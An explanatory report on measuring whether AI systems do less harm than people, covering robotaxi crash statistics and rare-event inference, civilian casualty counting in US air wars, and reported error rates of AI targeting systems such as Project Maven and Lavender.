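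Road type alone can produce a difference in crash rates. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million miles on city streets, and the software has no effect on safety. If drivers use it for trips that are 90% freeway, the crash rate with the software on will be 1.3 per million miles. If their other driving is 30% freeway, the rate with it off will be 3.1. The rate would be 58% lower with the software on, even though the software prevented no crashes.

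*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists road conditions, vehicle age and definitions of a crash as reasons national crash rates are often a poor benchmark. It also notes that police records don't show whether the automation was on. Without independent data, researchers have to rely on the rates that manufacturers choose to publish.

Crash counts also depend on how analysts treat last-second takeovers. If a driver grabs the wheel just before impact, an analyst who counts only crashes with the software on at impact will attribute the crash to the human. Teoh and colleagues counted such cases as automated driving, and NHTSA's reporting rule covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. For others to check its comparison, Tesla would need to publish crashes counted under a rule of this kind, along with miles by road type and location,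 with the software on and off.

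## Working out how much experience rare harms require

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 180 injury crashes, which is plenty for a comparison with human drivers. Fatal crashes are much rarer. An evaluator has to work out how many fatal crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance before drawing conclusions from few or no deaths.

### Expected counts and the rule of three

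The *expected count* is the benchmark rate multiplied by the exposure. In the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles. At the human rate, the expected count over that distance is 1.1.

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the *Poisson distribution* gives the chance of each possible count. With an expected count of μ, the chance of exactly *k* events is

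e^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!

When μ is 1.1, the chance is 33% for no events, 37% for one, 20% for two and 10% for three or more. A driver of average safety would have had a one-in-three chance of matching Waymo's clean record, so the record showed little about deaths.

If μ events are expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. So after *n* trials with no events, a rate as high as about 3/*n* is still plausible. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If an AI sorts 300 emergency patients without a fatal mistake, its true rate of fatal mistakes could still be as high as one in 100. After Waymo's 50 million miles, a rate of up to 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles was still plausible, nearly three times the human rate. To rule out the human rate, its cars would have needed to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

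The rule works only if the evaluator knows *n*. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), Tesla reported no injury crashes from its robotaxis between August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Without the mileage, an evaluator can't tell how low a crash rate that record supports.

Even a very safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, if only because somebody else drives into one of its cars. Each one increases the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is below the human one:

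| Fatal crashes so far | Expected human count needed | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 136 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 215 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 286 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 352 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 477 |

Smaller advantages take far more miles to demonstrate. To have at least an 80% chance of passing this test, a fleet would need about 286 million miles if it truly had 80% fewer fatal crashes than people, about 880 million if it had 50% fewer, and about 6.5 billion if it had 20% fewer.

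In a similar calculation in 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock used the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes freeways. The IIHS rate, which counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and excludes freeways, is about twice as high, so the distance needed is about half as long.

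### Waymo's fatal crashes

Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a page from a Texas law firm, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a car hit several stopped vehicles at about 95 miles per hour. One of them was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability, an incident tracker.
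- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. A second vehicle then struck the rider.
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him against an empty Waymo. EVWire reports that the Waymo had slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour, and that police said nobody was at fault.

Reyes found nothing establishing that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. NHTSA's crash reports can't settle the question because they record involvement rather than fault. NHTSA keeps older reports in a separate archive, so anyone who searched only the current file would miss the San Francisco crash.

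The blameless crashes still belong in the comparison, because the human figure also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. An analyst could instead remove blameless crashes from both sides. If half of the human involvements were blameless, the expected human count over Waymo's 271.3 million miles through June 2026 would fall from 6 to 3. If neither of Waymo's two crashes in that period was its fault, its count would fall to zero. Zero crashes against an expected 3 is right at the limit of the rule of three. But someone would have to judge fault in thousands of human crashes by the same standard.

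Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes, counting every involvement, while human drivers would have had about six over the same mileage. That is 67% fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. (The Dallas crash happened after June, in a city that the mileage doesn't cover.) Drivers of average safety would have had two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. This is why Waymo does not yet report deaths separately.

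The result is so close that the choice of benchmark could change it. Waymo would pass the test in the table if the human rate were 2.32 per 100 million miles instead of 2.2. The IIHS rate could easily be off by that much in either direction, because it covers whole urban regions and leaves out Atlanta, where Waymo also drives. More deaths could also change the result. Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that a November crash left one person with life-threatening injuries.

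### Serious injuries as a surrogate for deaths

A *surrogate outcome* is a more frequent event that evaluators measure in place of the rare harm that matters. Interval cancers served this purpose in the MASAI trial. Waymo counts crashes in which the police recorded that someone was incapacitated or killed. Its cars had 3 such crashes through June 2026, compared with about 58 expected from its human benchmark, a reduction of 95% with an interval from about 85% to 99%.

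Waymo has a good reason for counting deaths together with serious injuries. If a car turned every serious crash into a fatal one, a count of serious injuries alone would make it look much safer.

The surrogate also gives an answer sooner. By the end of 2025, Waymo had had 3 such crashes, compared with about 38 expected. It therefore added none over roughly the next 100 million miles, compared with about 20 expected for human drivers. By the rule of three, those miles alone put its rate at least 85% below the human one. The recent count may still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report by publication.

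Getting from serious crashes to deaths takes one more step:

fatal crash rate = rate of serious or fatal crashes × share of those that are fatal

About 10% of human drivers' serious crashes are fatal (6 of 58), although the two figures come from different studies. At that rate, Waymo's 3 serious crashes would imply about 0.3 fatal ones, and the chance of two or more would be only about 4%. Waymo had two fatal crashes, and if its count of serious crashes includes both, as its definition requires, two of the three were fatal.

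Three crashes are too few to estimate a share, and counting by Waymo's own injury labels gives a larger number. Teoh and colleagues found two driverless Waymo crashes labelled serious through 2024, and Reyes counts four Waymo reports with that label between June 2025 and July 2026. With the two deaths, the total is eight, not counting any serious injuries from early 2025. Eight would still be 86% fewer than 58. The injury record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than people, but it doesn't justify applying the 95% figure to deaths.

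Using all injury crashes would give more data but would predict deaths less reliably. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about 17% in its human benchmark. Low-speed collisions of this kind rarely kill anyone, so the share of injury crashes that are fatal probably differs between Waymo and human drivers.

### When the worst errors are of a different kind

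Speeding, drunkenness and distraction cause many human crashes, both minor and fatal, so injuries and deaths tend to rise and fall together. Injuries are therefore a reasonable surrogate for deaths when a driverless car makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, but fewer of them. The inference from injuries to deaths fails if the car's worst mistakes differ from the ones that cause its ordinary crashes.

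Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers' mistakes explained most of them, while Waymo's errors were mainly stopping in the wrong place. One Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. If they had died, Waymo's comparison would have left out their deaths because nothing touched the Waymo.

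Cruise, a former competitor, had a worse failure in 2023. Another vehicle hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped on top of her and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have known she was there, and no count of minor collisions would have predicted this failure.

Cars in a fleet also share software, so they can make the same mistake at about the same time. According to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page, 13 Waymo cars reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones between 11 April and 18 May 2026. A recall followed (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In April, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, apparently causing several crashes.

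Shared mistakes break the assumption that crashes are independent. Suppose a software flaw appears on average once per 500 million miles and causes ten fatal crashes before the company can stop its fleet. The long-run rate is 2 per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. But the fleet would have a 58% chance of driving 271 million miles before the flaw appeared. The rule of three applies to appearances of the flaw rather than to crashes, so ruling out a flaw this common would take 1.5 billion miles in which it never appeared. An evaluator can't wait that long, so they should look at recalls, near misses and tests of unusual situations as well as crashes.

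### Adding simulation and prior evidence

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the software doesn't repeat fatal human errors. The simulations can't reveal errors that only software makes, because every scenario began with a crash between human drivers.

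An analyst can combine such evidence with the road record by using a *prior*, which is what they believed before seeing the data on deaths. One simple method is to express the prior as imaginary experience and add it to the real experience, which here is two fatal crashes where six were expected.

| Starting view | Imaginary experience | Combined estimate | Chance that the rate is below the human one |
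|---|---|---|---|
| The injury and simulation results largely carry over to deaths | 1 crash where 5 were expected | 73% fewer | 99.9% |
| Very unsure | 1 crash where 1 was expected | 57% fewer | 97% |
| Fairly confident that there is no difference | 10 crashes where 10 were expected | 25% fewer | 87% |

All three analysts think Waymo's cars probably have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but they disagree widely about how many fewer. When the answer depends this much on the prior, an evaluator should publish results for several priors, because a company that reports only the first row is mostly reporting its own assumptions.

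### New cities and new software

Insurers have long had to set prices for customers with little history. Their method, *credibility weighting*, blends a customer's own record with the average for a larger group:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × group average

The weight *Z* is *w* / (*w* + *K*), where *w* is the amount of experience. *K* is large when chance causes most of the variation in the records, and small when the customers really differ. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this formula to 648 Waymo crashes of any severity between June 2025 and April 2026. The group average was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

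| City | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Even with 134 crashes, Phoenix's own record gets less than half the weight. Fatal crashes are about 250 times rarer than these crashes even at the human rate, so an estimate of fatal crashes in a new city would come almost entirely from the other cities' records. That is reasonable only if the new city resembles them.

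The same paper predicts crash rates for cities where the model has no local data, relying most on data from existing cities with similar streets. For Denver, the 95% range is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, and for Miami it is 0.05 to 11.3. The midpoints for both cities are below the rate in any of the four existing cities, which makes them hard to believe. The width of the ranges is more useful, because it shows how little we can learn about a new city from miles driven in others. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to cities where Waymo does not yet operate.

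Miles driven before a software update are also weaker evidence about the updated car, because it may make different mistakes. Waymo pools all its miles regardless of version. It argues that splitting them would leave too few for a comparison, and that studies of automatic braking also pooled different systems. Pooling is fair for measuring the service's effect so far, but a city deciding about next year's cars needs to know about the current version. Waymo doesn't publish its miles by software version, so outsiders can't work out a rate for each.

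An evaluator can discount the old miles instead of discarding them. If 200 million of the 271.3 million miles came before a major update and each counted as half a mile, the fleet's total would be equivalent to 171 million miles. The number of fatal crashes expected from human drivers would fall from 6 to 3.8, and any fatal crashes the fleet had before the update would also count as half. The right discount depends on how much the update changed, so the evaluator should try several.

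### Reporting a result that doesn't settle the question

When there is too little data to tell whether the AI or people do less harm, the report should give the number of events, the exposure, the number of events expected for people and the uncertainty interval. Summarizing Waymo's fatal crashes as "no significant difference" would be misleading, because readers may think its cars and human drivers are equally safe. The data on deaths also don't support "proven to save lives".

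The report should give the surrogate result beside the direct one, label it as a surrogate, and state the assumption that links it to deaths. It should also state how much more experience would settle the question. Waymo's cars covered about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. With no further fatal crashes in the same cities, they would have reached the 286 million miles in the table within a month. One more fatal crash would have pushed the target back by about four months.

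The evaluator should choose the test and its date in advance. An operator that checks every month and announces the first favourable result will sometimes pass by luck. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks first and compares results once calculations suggest it has enough miles to detect a difference. This approach reduces the risk of a lucky pass. A city may still have to decide before the answer is clear, since waiting will also lead to more deaths if the cars are safer.

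## Checking who keeps the record of civilian harm in war

Outsiders can check Waymo's list of crashes against police reports and insurance claims. In an air war, the force that drops the bombs usually holds the only full list of strikes, and it also decides which reported deaths to confirm. We need an error rate for people to judge whether an AI chooses targets with fewer errors, but estimates of that rate can differ thirtyfold depending on who counts the deaths.

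### How the US military assesses a report

The procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), an instruction that covers all US military operations. It gives each regional command a small team, called a civilian harm assessment cell, to handle reports.

1. A report arrives from the unit that made the strike, another government agency, an ally, a charity, a journalist or a member of the public. The cell needs a date, time and specific location, and some indication that people may have been hurt and that US forces may have caused it.
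2. In an initial review, staff look for duplicate reports and search the command's records for an operation that fits. If they find none, they can recommend closing the case.
3. Otherwise, assessors gather evidence such as strike video, intelligence reports, satellite images, witness interviews and social media posts. Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part.
4. The assessors decide whether US forces "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties, and estimate how many people died and how many were injured.
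5. The commander, or someone the commander appoints, approves the report, sends it back or gives the case to another unit.
6. The command publishes results at least quarterly, with some exceptions. It must reopen a case if new information could change the result.

A case meets the standard of proof if there is reason to believe that US forces killed civilians and no stronger reason to believe otherwise. That standard is not especially demanding, so undercounting is more likely to come from the other steps. A gap in the strike records can end a case at the initial review, and assessors who look at little evidence will find few deaths. The officer who approves the result may also command the forces that made the strike. The official toll leaves out cases closed for lack of information, just as it leaves out reports that proved false.

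The official count for 2025 shows how little evidence may be available. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in three air strikes in Yemen. The unit involved interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the sites because the area was contested. For the third strike, the report's table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two numbers. The published totals match the table, but if the text is right, the death toll is 132.

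Another 15 incidents in Yemen, all reported by non-governmental organisations (NGOs), were still under assessment in February 2026. Corrections can take years. The same report adds a teenage boy to the toll of a 2018 strike in Somalia, after civil society groups supplied new information.

### How outside groups count

Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, works mainly from public material such as local news, social media posts and statements by the warring parties. Its researchers group the reports by incident, grade how well the sources support each incident, and give a minimum and maximum number of deaths. They record victims individually where they can. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group documented the names and ages of those killed at a school in Minab, Iran.

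This method misses deaths that nobody reports publicly, which are most likely in remote places and during internet blackouts. It can also overcount. Airwars may count one victim twice if reports spell the name differently, relatives may describe a fighter as a civilian, and people on the ground often can't tell whose aircraft dropped a bomb. Airwars can't check its findings against the military's strike records.

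Investigators who visit the site can correct some of these mistakes by talking to survivors and examining the damage. But they reach few places, often long after the strike, and if a whole family died, there may be nobody left to interview.

### The campaign against Islamic State

A US-led coalition began bombing the armed group Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014. By late 2021, the coalition had acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians in about 35,000 strikes. Airwars estimated that the strikes had killed roughly 8,200 to 13,200 civilians, or six to nine times as many.

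In 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published an investigation in the *New York Times Magazine*. They had visited strike sites in northern Iraq, interviewed witnesses and local officials, and checked locations with the coalition. In a sample of 103 strikes in three areas, about one in five had killed civilians. The coalition's figures implied a rate of one in 157 for all of Iraq.

| Who counted | What they counted | Rate |
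|---|---|---|
| Coalition, Iraq, to 2017 | 89 of about 14,000 strikes killed civilians | 0.6% of strikes |
| Khan and Gopal, three areas of Iraq | About a fifth of 103 strikes killed civilians | 20% of strikes |
| Coalition, Iraq and Syria | 1,417 deaths in about 35,000 strikes | 4 deaths per 100 strikes |
| Airwars, Iraq and Syria | 8,200 to 13,200 deaths in the same strikes | 23 to 38 deaths per 100 strikes |

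Suppose investigators visited the site of every strike an AI had helped to plan and found that 5% had killed civilians. That is eight times the coalition's rate for Iraq but a quarter of the rate Khan and Gopal found. Khan and Gopal's rate is the fairer comparison because it also came from visits to strike sites. The comparison is still rough, because the three areas they studied may have been more dangerous for civilians than the rest of Iraq, and because the coalition sometimes logged several bombs in one place as a single strike.

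Khan's second investigation, which the *New York Times* published in 2021, helps explain the gap. She obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments, in which it had judged 216 reports credible. The military's investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Khan visited more than 100 sites. Even when the military accepted a report, it could count far too few deaths. It acknowledged between 7 and 24 civilian deaths in a 2016 attack on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, where Khan reported more than 120.

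An attack can also kill civilians even when the attacker chose the right target. The law of war allows some attacks that commanders expect to kill civilians, provided the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Khan and Gopal found no sign of an Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that had killed civilians. This suggests that roughly 10% of the strikes in their sample hit the wrong place or relied on bad intelligence, though fighters may have been at some sites and left no trace.

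### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white car in Kabul. The military said the strike had stopped an imminent attack by the local branch of Islamic State, and that further explosions suggested the car held explosives. Three days later, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it a "righteous strike".

Reporters for the *New York Times* traced the driver's day through security camera footage and interviews with his colleagues. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded into the car appeared to hold water. On 17 September the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other things, but found no violation of the law.

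The official account of the strike changed in 19 days from a successful attack on a terrorist to a mistake that killed ten people. The correction depended on reporters who could reach the site, cameras along the route, and an employer who could explain what Ahmadi had been doing. A similar mistake in a village under enemy control might have stayed on record as a success.

Other cases never reach an agreed answer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a US attack in Syria in 2019 that maimed a man named Barakat and killed two friends who were driving him home from work. Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing surveillance images, had reportedly detected their vehicle. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. An evaluator should mark such a strike as disputed and calculate the error rate with and without it.

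### Estimating deaths that no list contains

If two groups have independently listed victims by name, the overlap can indicate how many deaths both missed. Suppose one list has 60 names and another has 50, with 30 names on both. The first list therefore contains 60% of the deaths on the second. If it also contains 60% of all deaths, the total is 100. The two lists together name 80 people, so about 20 are missing. In general,

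estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) / names on both

Researchers call this *capture–recapture*, after a method of counting wild animals. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet*, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues used it to estimate deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza up to June 2024. They compared a hospital list, an online survey and social media obituaries, and arrived at 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval from 55,298 to 78,525. The Gaza health ministry had counted 37,877. The estimate includes fighters as well as civilians, so it can't be used directly as an error rate.

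The simple formula underestimates deaths if the lists tend to miss the same people. Suppose 50 people die in a city, where each list independently records 80% of deaths, and 100 die in the countryside, where each records 10%. Each list then has 50 names, with 33 in common, and the formula gives 76 deaths instead of 150. With three or more lists, analysts can correct for some of this dependence, but they can't be sure they have corrected for all of it. False entries and failed matches raise the estimate, because they reduce the share of names the lists have in common.

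Official and NGO lists are often far from independent. If the military confirmed only deaths that Airwars had already reported, every death on its list would also be on Airwars' list. The formula would then return Airwars' total, however many deaths both lists had missed.

### Making the record usable

The simplest remedy is to report the human and AI error rates separately for each source. If the AI does better than people in the official record but worse in Airwars' record, the evaluator should say so instead of averaging the two. A result that holds in both records is more convincing, unless one source took its cases from the other.

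Definitions can change a total as much as evidence can, so all parties should agree on them before the operation. Suppose a strike kills 40 women and children, 20 known fighters and 40 men whose role nobody can establish. The civilian toll is 40 if those men count as fighters and 80 if they count as civilians. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the official count for 2025 leaves out everyone killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The government calls its targets "narco-terrorists", while critics regard the dead as civilians.

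The force also needs to keep data on every strike, including those nobody complained about. The Department of Defense instruction requires commands to keep the date, place, type of operation, weapons and units for the cases they review, as far as practicable. Its minimum list doesn't include whether software proposed the target, so a complete file could still be useless for comparing AI with people. The file should also include the number of civilian deaths planners expected, because strikes that killed many more civilians than expected are better evidence of error than the total death toll.

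Someone outside the chain of command should then investigate a random sample of strikes. The instruction bars people who took part in a strike from assessing it, but the assessors' findings still go to the commander for approval. An outside team would need to report to someone other than the commander and have access to the strike records.

The most serious practical objection is that a team may not be able to reach every site. If it picked 200 strikes at random, reached 150 of the sites and found civilian deaths at 30, the share of strikes that killed civilians would be between 15% and 40%, depending on the 50 sites it couldn't reach. Even that wide range would have ruled out the coalition's 0.6%.

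Commanders also worry about propaganda, because an armed group that controls an area can inflate death tolls, frighten witnesses and pass off dead fighters as civilians. Investigators can ask for names and photographs, compare them with satellite images and recalculate the total without the doubtful reports. But for Airwars' lowest figure for the campaign against Islamic State to match the coalition's, about 83% of the deaths would have to be falsely reported or caused by someone other than the coalition. Propaganda alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, especially since ground investigations also found far more deaths than the coalition did.

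The objection about secrecy is partly valid too. Strike video can reveal what a drone can see, and intelligence files can expose informants. The Department of War also argues that its assessments draw on planning data and intelligence that NGOs don't have. These are reasons to use investigators with security clearance and to publish totals without the underlying files, but they don't justify letting the military alone judge its own record.

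Some armed forces have become more open about civilian harm. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that the Dutch defence ministry plans to publish its civilian harm assessments on a rolling basis. In 2026 the ministry also disclosed that it had apologised and offered compensation for an air strike on a university building in Mosul a decade earlier. A correction that takes this long comes too late to help decide whether to use an AI.

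### The Pentagon's civilian harm offices since 2025

The United States had been building much of this system. A 2022 plan called for specialist staff, common procedures and a shared database, and nearly all of its 166 positions were filled by October 2024, according to CIVIC (2024), an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict. In March 2025, staff learned that the policy office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which handles training and research, would close, as Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*.

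The Center survived, but its staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the whole programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was left with one person working on civilian protection. It had told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that cuts would raise the risk of hitting the wrong targets.

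The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Army stopped funding the database while it was on track for first use in October 2025. The committee in charge of the plan did not meet between December 2024 and September 2025. The law still requires a civilian casualty policy and a working Center, but the Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with it.

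The Intercept reports that in May 2026, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran, Central Command's chief knew of one active civilian casualty investigation. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in that war. When Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the US attack on Venezuela, it found that the responsible command had no way to receive such reports.

The Center has also developed an AI assistant that analyses data about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise it reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%. That figure does not measure how many civilians the assessments overlooked.

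The 2023 instruction was still in force as of August 2026, according to Thompson and colleagues. ProPublica describes an April proposal to rebuild the programme with 70 full-time staff and says a partial revival could come soon. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting on civilian protection at NATO headquarters. It had co-founded the group that met, according to Allam and Rose in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026).

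The cuts could mislead anyone who compares older strikes with newer ones that used more AI. With fewer assessors, the military may confirm a smaller share of the civilian deaths it causes, and an evaluator could easily credit the AI with the resulting drop in confirmed deaths.

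## Judging claims about AI in military targeting

Even a complete count of civilian deaths would not show whether software chooses targets better than people do. An outsider also needs to know what the software did before each strike, because "AI targeting" covers several tasks, and only some of them have answers that anyone can check.

### Which tasks have a right answer

| Task | Is there a right answer? | What a test can measure |
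|---|---|---|
| Detect a vehicle in an image | Yes | Misses and false alarms |
| Establish a building's current use | Yes, though someone may have to visit or check other records | Misses and false alarms |
| Decide that a person is a combatant | Often disputed, in fact and in law | Agreement with a panel under a stated definition |
| Predict how many civilians an attack will kill | Yes, if someone investigates afterwards | The gap between predicted and actual deaths |
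| Weigh those deaths against the military advantage | No | Only consistency with a rule that somebody chose |

Someone on the ground could settle whether an image shows a truck, but perhaps not whether its driver is a combatant. Analysts may disagree about whether a cook who lives with an armed group also fights for it, and lawyers disagree about which facts matter. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 counts people as members of an armed group only if their continuing role is to fight, while the US military uses a broader definition. Killing the cook could therefore be an error under one definition and correct under the other. Some labels have no public definition. The Intercept (2019) describes how the US military linked people killed in Somalia to the armed group al-Shabaab without explaining what counted as a link.

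The last task has no agreed answer to check against, because the law bans excessive civilian harm without saying how many deaths a given military advantage justifies. One commander might accept five civilian deaths to destroy a rocket store, while another would accept only one. Software trained on the first commander's decisions would match them and often contradict the second's, but neither comparison would show how often the software was wrong.

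A good score at detecting vehicles is little evidence of accuracy in later judgments, such as whether the occupants are fighters, and better detection can make errors in those judgments more harmful. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles cross an area, and analysts mistake the occupants of a tenth of the vehicles they see for fighters. If people spot 60 of the vehicles, the analysts will wrongly approve six attacks. If software spots 90 and the analysts judge as before, they will wrongly approve nine.

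Something like this may have happened in the 2019 attack on Barakat and his friends, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on a compound 300 metres away, where special forces were raiding the home of Islamic State's leader. According to Shabibi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A detection test would count that as a success for the AI and a miss for the people, but Barakat says all three men were farm workers.

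### Project Maven's detection rates

The software at Barisha came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to find people and vehicles in drone footage automatically. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite, drone and radar data with intelligence reports. It can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose weapons. The system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

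The best-known comparison with people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times' account of the data, Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, and Maven fell below 30% in bad conditions. The journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives lower figures for the first generation of models, which scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%.

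These figures suggest that people were better at recognising objects, but they don't separate misses from false alarms. They also describe older software, so they are weak evidence about the system that US forces used in Iran in 2026.

Accuracy per image also doesn't account for how many images analysts and software can each examine. Suppose 1,000 hours of footage contain 100 military vehicles, spread evenly, and analysts have time to watch 200 hours. If they recognise 84% of the vehicles they see, they find about 17. Software that recognises only 60% but scans all the footage finds 60. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many civilian vehicles the software also flags, which the published rates don't show.

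### Lavender's reported 10% error rate

Lavender, an Israeli system, was reportedly used to identify combatants, although who counts as a combatant is disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak flagged as many as 37,000 people. According to these sources, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the list. Some officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

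The Israeli military denied this. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that the military does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. No outsider has been able to inspect the sample or the approval records, so the 10% figure remains a claim by anonymous officers.

If the claim is true, up to 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours.

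A developer could describe the same result more favourably. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 false alarms would give a specificity above 99.8%. Most people in Gaza were not militants, so even a tiny false alarm rate produced thousands of wrong names.

The check of the sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is not the same as fighting for it, since Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration. Abraham's article also gives no comparable error rate for officers who chose targets without Lavender, so the 10% can't show whether the software made errors more or less often than they did.

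The number of wrong names also depends on where the military sets the cut-off. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with an invented case in which a system scores residents from 1 to 10 and treats anyone with at least 7 as a member of the opposing army. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence against a man who scores exactly 7, and skips part of it. Lowering the cut-off to 6 would add more names, on weaker evidence, even if the software stayed the same.

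### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017, according to Manson. In November 2026 Shabibi published an analysis with Airwars and The Intercept that compares alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the article and gives the counts below, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

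| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher rate of deaths per strike.

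Chance could explain the change per strike. The shares are about 9 of 64 strikes (one in 7) and about 31 of 153 (one in 5). The second share is about 6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 points lower to 17 points higher.

The Intercept (2020) reported that the rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The looser rules covered all of the second period but only about nine months of the first. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

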